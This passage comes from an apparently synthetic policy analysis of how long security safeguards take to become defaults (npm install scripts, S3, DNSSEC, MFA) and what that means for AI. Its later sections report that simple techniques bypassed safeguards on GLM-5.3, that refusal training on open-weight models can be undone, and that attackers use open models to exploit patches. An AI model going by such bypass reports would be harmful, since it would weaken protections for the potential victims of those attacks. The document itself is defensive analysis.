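| DNSSEC | 2008 | Not yet | Not yet | 18 years so far | 18 years so far | No date set |

The two npm lags are minimums, because version 12 may not have reached every new user yet. If both lags are counted as ending in July 2026, twelve of the nineteen safeguards have become defaults, with a median lag of between four and six years, depending on the start dates used. Including the seven that have not yet become defaults, using the Kaplan-Meier method, raises the median to between six and a half and almost nine years. With so few cases, adding or removing one could change this estimate by two years.

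Existing users did worse, since only three of the safeguards now cover them without requiring them to upgrade or make a choice: Chrome's HTTPS warnings, DMARC for bulk email and PyPI's 2FA rule. In each case, the organization that set the default also runs the service or sends out the updates.

Newer safeguards seem to become defaults faster. The estimated median lag is a little over two years for the seven recommended since September 2022, compared with almost nine for the twelve older ones. But only three of those seven have become defaults, and one of the three is a single npm setting. A recent safeguard is also more likely to attract attention if it has already become a default.

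That problem affects the whole table. The table includes only cases that somebody documented, often after the default had changed, so it cannot prove that any event caused a change. This selection probably also makes the typical lag look shorter than it is.

### What came before the quick changes

A damaging attack cannot shorten the years that went by before it happened. A fairer test is how soon the default changed afterwards.

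| Attack | Default that would have helped | Time from attack to default |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, October 2016 | Unique device passwords in California | 3 years 3 months |
| Ransom attacks on MongoDB, early 2017 | No outside connections | Less than a year |
| Ransom attacks on Elasticsearch, early 2017 | Passwords | 5 years |
| eslint-scope theft, July 2018 | npm blocks install scripts | 8 years |
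| Capital One theft, disclosed July 2019 | Version 2 of the metadata service | Not yet, after 7 years |
| Thefts from Snowflake's customers, 2024 | MFA for new accounts | Several months |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | npm blocks install scripts | 10 months |

The npm rows are the most useful comparison because they cover the same safeguard. npm left install scripts on after the eslint-scope theft and turned them off ten months after the Shai-Hulud worm. The worm was a bigger shock because it spread by itself. But GitHub had also bought npm between the two incidents, and when the worm appeared, pnpm had been blocking scripts for eight months without losing its users.

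It also helps if the safeguard already exists when the attack happens. Snowflake offered MFA before the thefts and only had to require it. Amazon had no session tokens in July 2019. It released them four months later, but requiring them was a separate decision, which it still hasn't made.

Control by a single firm predicts a short lag less reliably than one might expect. Amazon controlled the defaults for both S3 and its metadata service, and npm's owners could have blocked install scripts in any year since 2016. Control does let a firm move quickly once it has decided. Google and Yahoo gave bulk email senders four months' notice of a rule that had been voluntary for twelve years. When no one is in control, even a good safeguard can stall, as DNSSEC did. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Its standard dates from 1998, but only about half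 of internet users have it.

Free tools helped HTTPS spread a great deal, because the price and difficulty of certificates were the main obstacles for small sites. They helped MFA much less, and few of Microsoft's business users turned it on after it became free. Most of the other settings in the table cost nothing from the start, so price can't explain why they stayed off. Removing work seems to matter more than removing a fee, as it did with Let's Encrypt's automatic certificates and PyPI's trusted publishing.

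Mandates work fairly quickly for the people they bind. The share of federal websites using HTTPS roughly doubled in the eighteen months after the White House order. The government's earlier order on DNSSEC led few domain owners outside government to adopt it. A mandate can save a lot of time once it is in force, but passing one can take years. The first advice on device passwords came more than six years before a law took effect.

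A rival's example probably shortens the lag most when customers can switch easily. Five tools that install or update packages introduced waiting periods between July and November 2025, and their maintainers knew that developers could move to another tool. Google protected its metadata service in 2013 and Microsoft did so in 2017, but Amazon did not follow until after the Capital One theft. Moving a company's servers to another cloud is much harder than changing package managers, so Amazon was less likely to lose customers by waiting.

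For agents, Bucknall and colleagues suggest copying what worked for HTTPS. Someone could offer free, automatic checks of MCP servers, the official development kits could warn users when an agent connects to an unchecked server, and governments or large companies could refuse to use such servers. Free help also had support among the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted, who ranked an open collection of vetted AI security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective of their priorities. None of these measures will help until someone has worked out what a server must do to pass the checks, which nobody has done for some agent risks.

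### Hosted models can change overnight

The strongest reason to expect shorter lags for AI is that a few companies run the most capable models on their own servers. These are closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Every request goes through the developer, so the developer can add a filter, watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Nobody has to install anything, so the default lag and the enforcement lag can end on the same day. The three safeguards in the table that fully reached existing users had much the same advantage.

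A developer can also apply a restriction when it first releases a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws. Nobody had the unrestricted version beforehand, so the restriction didn't disrupt existing users or software.

But Amazon could have changed its customers' settings quickly too, and it mostly chose not to. AI companies have similar reasons to hesitate. Security researchers ask a model for many of the same things as criminals do, so a strict filter can block paying customers doing legitimate work.

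The advantage also covers only the provider's own servers. An AI company can update its model for everyone, but it can't add a login to somebody else's MCP server or put a sandbox around an agent that another company wrote. The people in charge of MCP could change its specification quickly. According to Bucknall and colleagues, two lead maintainers have the final say and hold their posts for life. Bucknall and colleagues worry, with good reason, about the legitimacy of that arrangement, but it makes decisions easier to reach than in an open standards body. The owners of thousands of existing servers would still have to adopt the change.

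### Downloaded models and self-run agents

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and change it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that after releasing the weights, a developer can no longer see how people use the model or take it back, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI also lists benefits of open weights. Companies can keep their data on their own machines, nobody can withdraw a model they depend on, and some safety research needs the weights.

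A developer of open models therefore has to get the safeguards right before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That does not seem to have been enough. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier open models.

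Z.ai could build better safeguards into its next model, and ordinary users would probably get them soon because people like to move to the newest version. Criminals have no reason to switch if the old model still does what they want, so the enforcement lag for a downloaded model may never end for the users whom safeguards most need to stop.

Self-run servers and agents have a milder problem, which is that some owners don't update them, as with the exposed Ollama servers. A safe default in a new version would reach many of these systems slowly, if at all.

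Some safeguards are delayed by unfinished research as well as slow adoption. Turning on an unreliable defence against prompt injection for everyone could repeat the mistake employers made with compulsory password changes. It would add work and might give people false confidence.

Competition can also make developers hesitate to add safeguards that irritate users, because a customer who dislikes the checks on a closed model can often find a cheaper open one. In AISI's long simulated attacks, a run at list prices cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Competition helped pnpm's users because they wanted install scripts blocked, but far fewer customers will ask for a safeguard that mostly protects other people. Gekker and colleagues recommend public money for security measures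 that no single company can justify commercially, which seems right for safeguards of this kind.

### How much time there is to adapt

Long lags are tolerable if the danger grows slowly, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, deciding to adopt those products, and the products' spread through society. That spread can require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws, and they argue that it is especially slow where safety is critical. In a slide presentation of the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, and advises governments to improve resilience and promote AI's spread.

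This argument is good for hospitals and power companies but weaker for their attackers. A criminal group doesn't have to satisfy a regulator or retrain its staff before it tries a new model. Whatever makes a hospital slow to adopt AI probably also makes it slow to adopt safeguards, as the lags in the table suggest. Slow diffusion could therefore leave the defenders further behind.

AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. Toner estimates that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer only a couple of years later. Permanently keeping a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it would therefore require controls over more and more people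 and machines. Nuclear weapons were easier to control because they need enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling them still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner would instead use the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the day that ability becomes widely available. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, during which governments and companies know what is coming and can strengthen their defences, for example by helping power grid operators improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

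Developers can lengthen a buffer by holding back open versions for a while, and researchers can do so by predicting a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough if progress is very fast or several dangers arrive together, and does not apply the idea to the risk of AI systems taking control.

Mythos Preview gave defenders a buffer of this kind. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, they judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had comparable skills. The research group Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3 slightly lower, at 160 on its index of cyber ability against 165 for Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report these figures in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores rest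 on only a few tests. Five months was long enough to find thousands of flaws, but far too short for most of the changes of default in the table.

Some forecasters expect much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* reports a debate in which the forecaster Eli Lifland accepted that Kapoor's decades-long timeline was plausible but held to a shorter one. Lyptus Research has measured progress in hacking. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

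The difference between the two rates grows over time. After eight months, tasks are about 1.8 times as long at the slower rate and 2.6 times as long at the faster one. After four and a half years, they are about 46 and 700 times as long. Trends seldom hold for that long, but even at the slower rate, a safeguard that waits four and a half years could face a very different attacker from the one its designers planned for.

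### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

By autumn 2026 attackers were already using AI agents in large numbers. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers take software made for testing a company's defences and run it with a cheap open model or with illegally resold access to a closed one. The agents are fast, thorough and cheap to run, but they are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now.

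The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the agents exploited. It said nearly all the attacks it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience and means that many victims lacked protections that already existed. But the agency did not publish a count, and it sees mainly what organisations report. Best practice also includes work that no default can do, such as finding and deleting a forgotten key.

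Forgotten access keys are now much more dangerous. The NCSC warns that an AI agent can find a key or an unprotected service within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Old keys are still common on AWS and Google Cloud.

Software flaws add to the pressure. Datadog attributes the fourfold rise in known serious flaws per cloud service between February and November 2026 to AI models that are good at finding them. The study counts flaws in the third-party code a service uses, and many were probably present but undiscovered in February. Finding them helps security in the long run because developers can then fix them, but until a company installs the fixes, attackers have more known flaws to exploit. Google Cloud estimates that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with a software flaw.

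Even a published fix can help an attacker. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Britain's cyber agency has told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. In November its chief warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*).

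### A safeguard published in December 2026

Suppose a company publishes a new safeguard in December 2026, and recommends it and offers it as an option the same day. If the safeguard is meant to stop attacks that only the best closed models can carry out at that point, the time available to make it an enforced default depends on how far open models are behind those closed models.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones run from about three to seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared general ability on 3 December and found the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best public closed ones and the best American open model 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January at four months. The gap seems to be longer for hacking. AISI measured four to seven months for models released in spring and early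 summer, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured six to seven months for GLM-5.3. These estimates are based on test scores, and companies may have stronger models that they haven't released.

On those estimates, open models reach the closed level of December 2026 between March and July 2027.

| Time to become a default | Similar past case | Date of the default | Delay after open models catch up |
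|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | pnpm's waiting period, counted from its optional setting (7 months) | August 2027 | 1 to 5 months |
| 4½ years | Block Public Access for S3 | June 2031 | 3 years 11 months to 4 years 3 months |
| 10 years | Install scripts in npm | December 2036 | 9 years 5 months to 9 years 9 months |

Even the eight-month default arrives slightly too late. Of the three, only it would be in place well before November 2028, when the NCSC's two-year warning runs out. A late default is still worth having, since attackers will keep using these models for years. All three dates apply only to new users. Existing users could remain exposed for much longer, unless the company runs the service itself.

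The table also leaves out risks that arise before the gap closes. The NCSC's report of resold access means that some attackers already use closed models, so the months before an open model catches up are not entirely safe. A new attack method could also suddenly make an older open model more dangerous, which is one of Toner's worries.

A company could gain time by publishing a safeguard before it releases the model. If it foresaw the dangerous ability and published the safeguard six months before release, it would have nine to thirteen months until open models caught up. That would be long enough for a safeguard that takes eight months to become a default. For a lag as long as S3's, the company would have to foresee the ability about four years before release.
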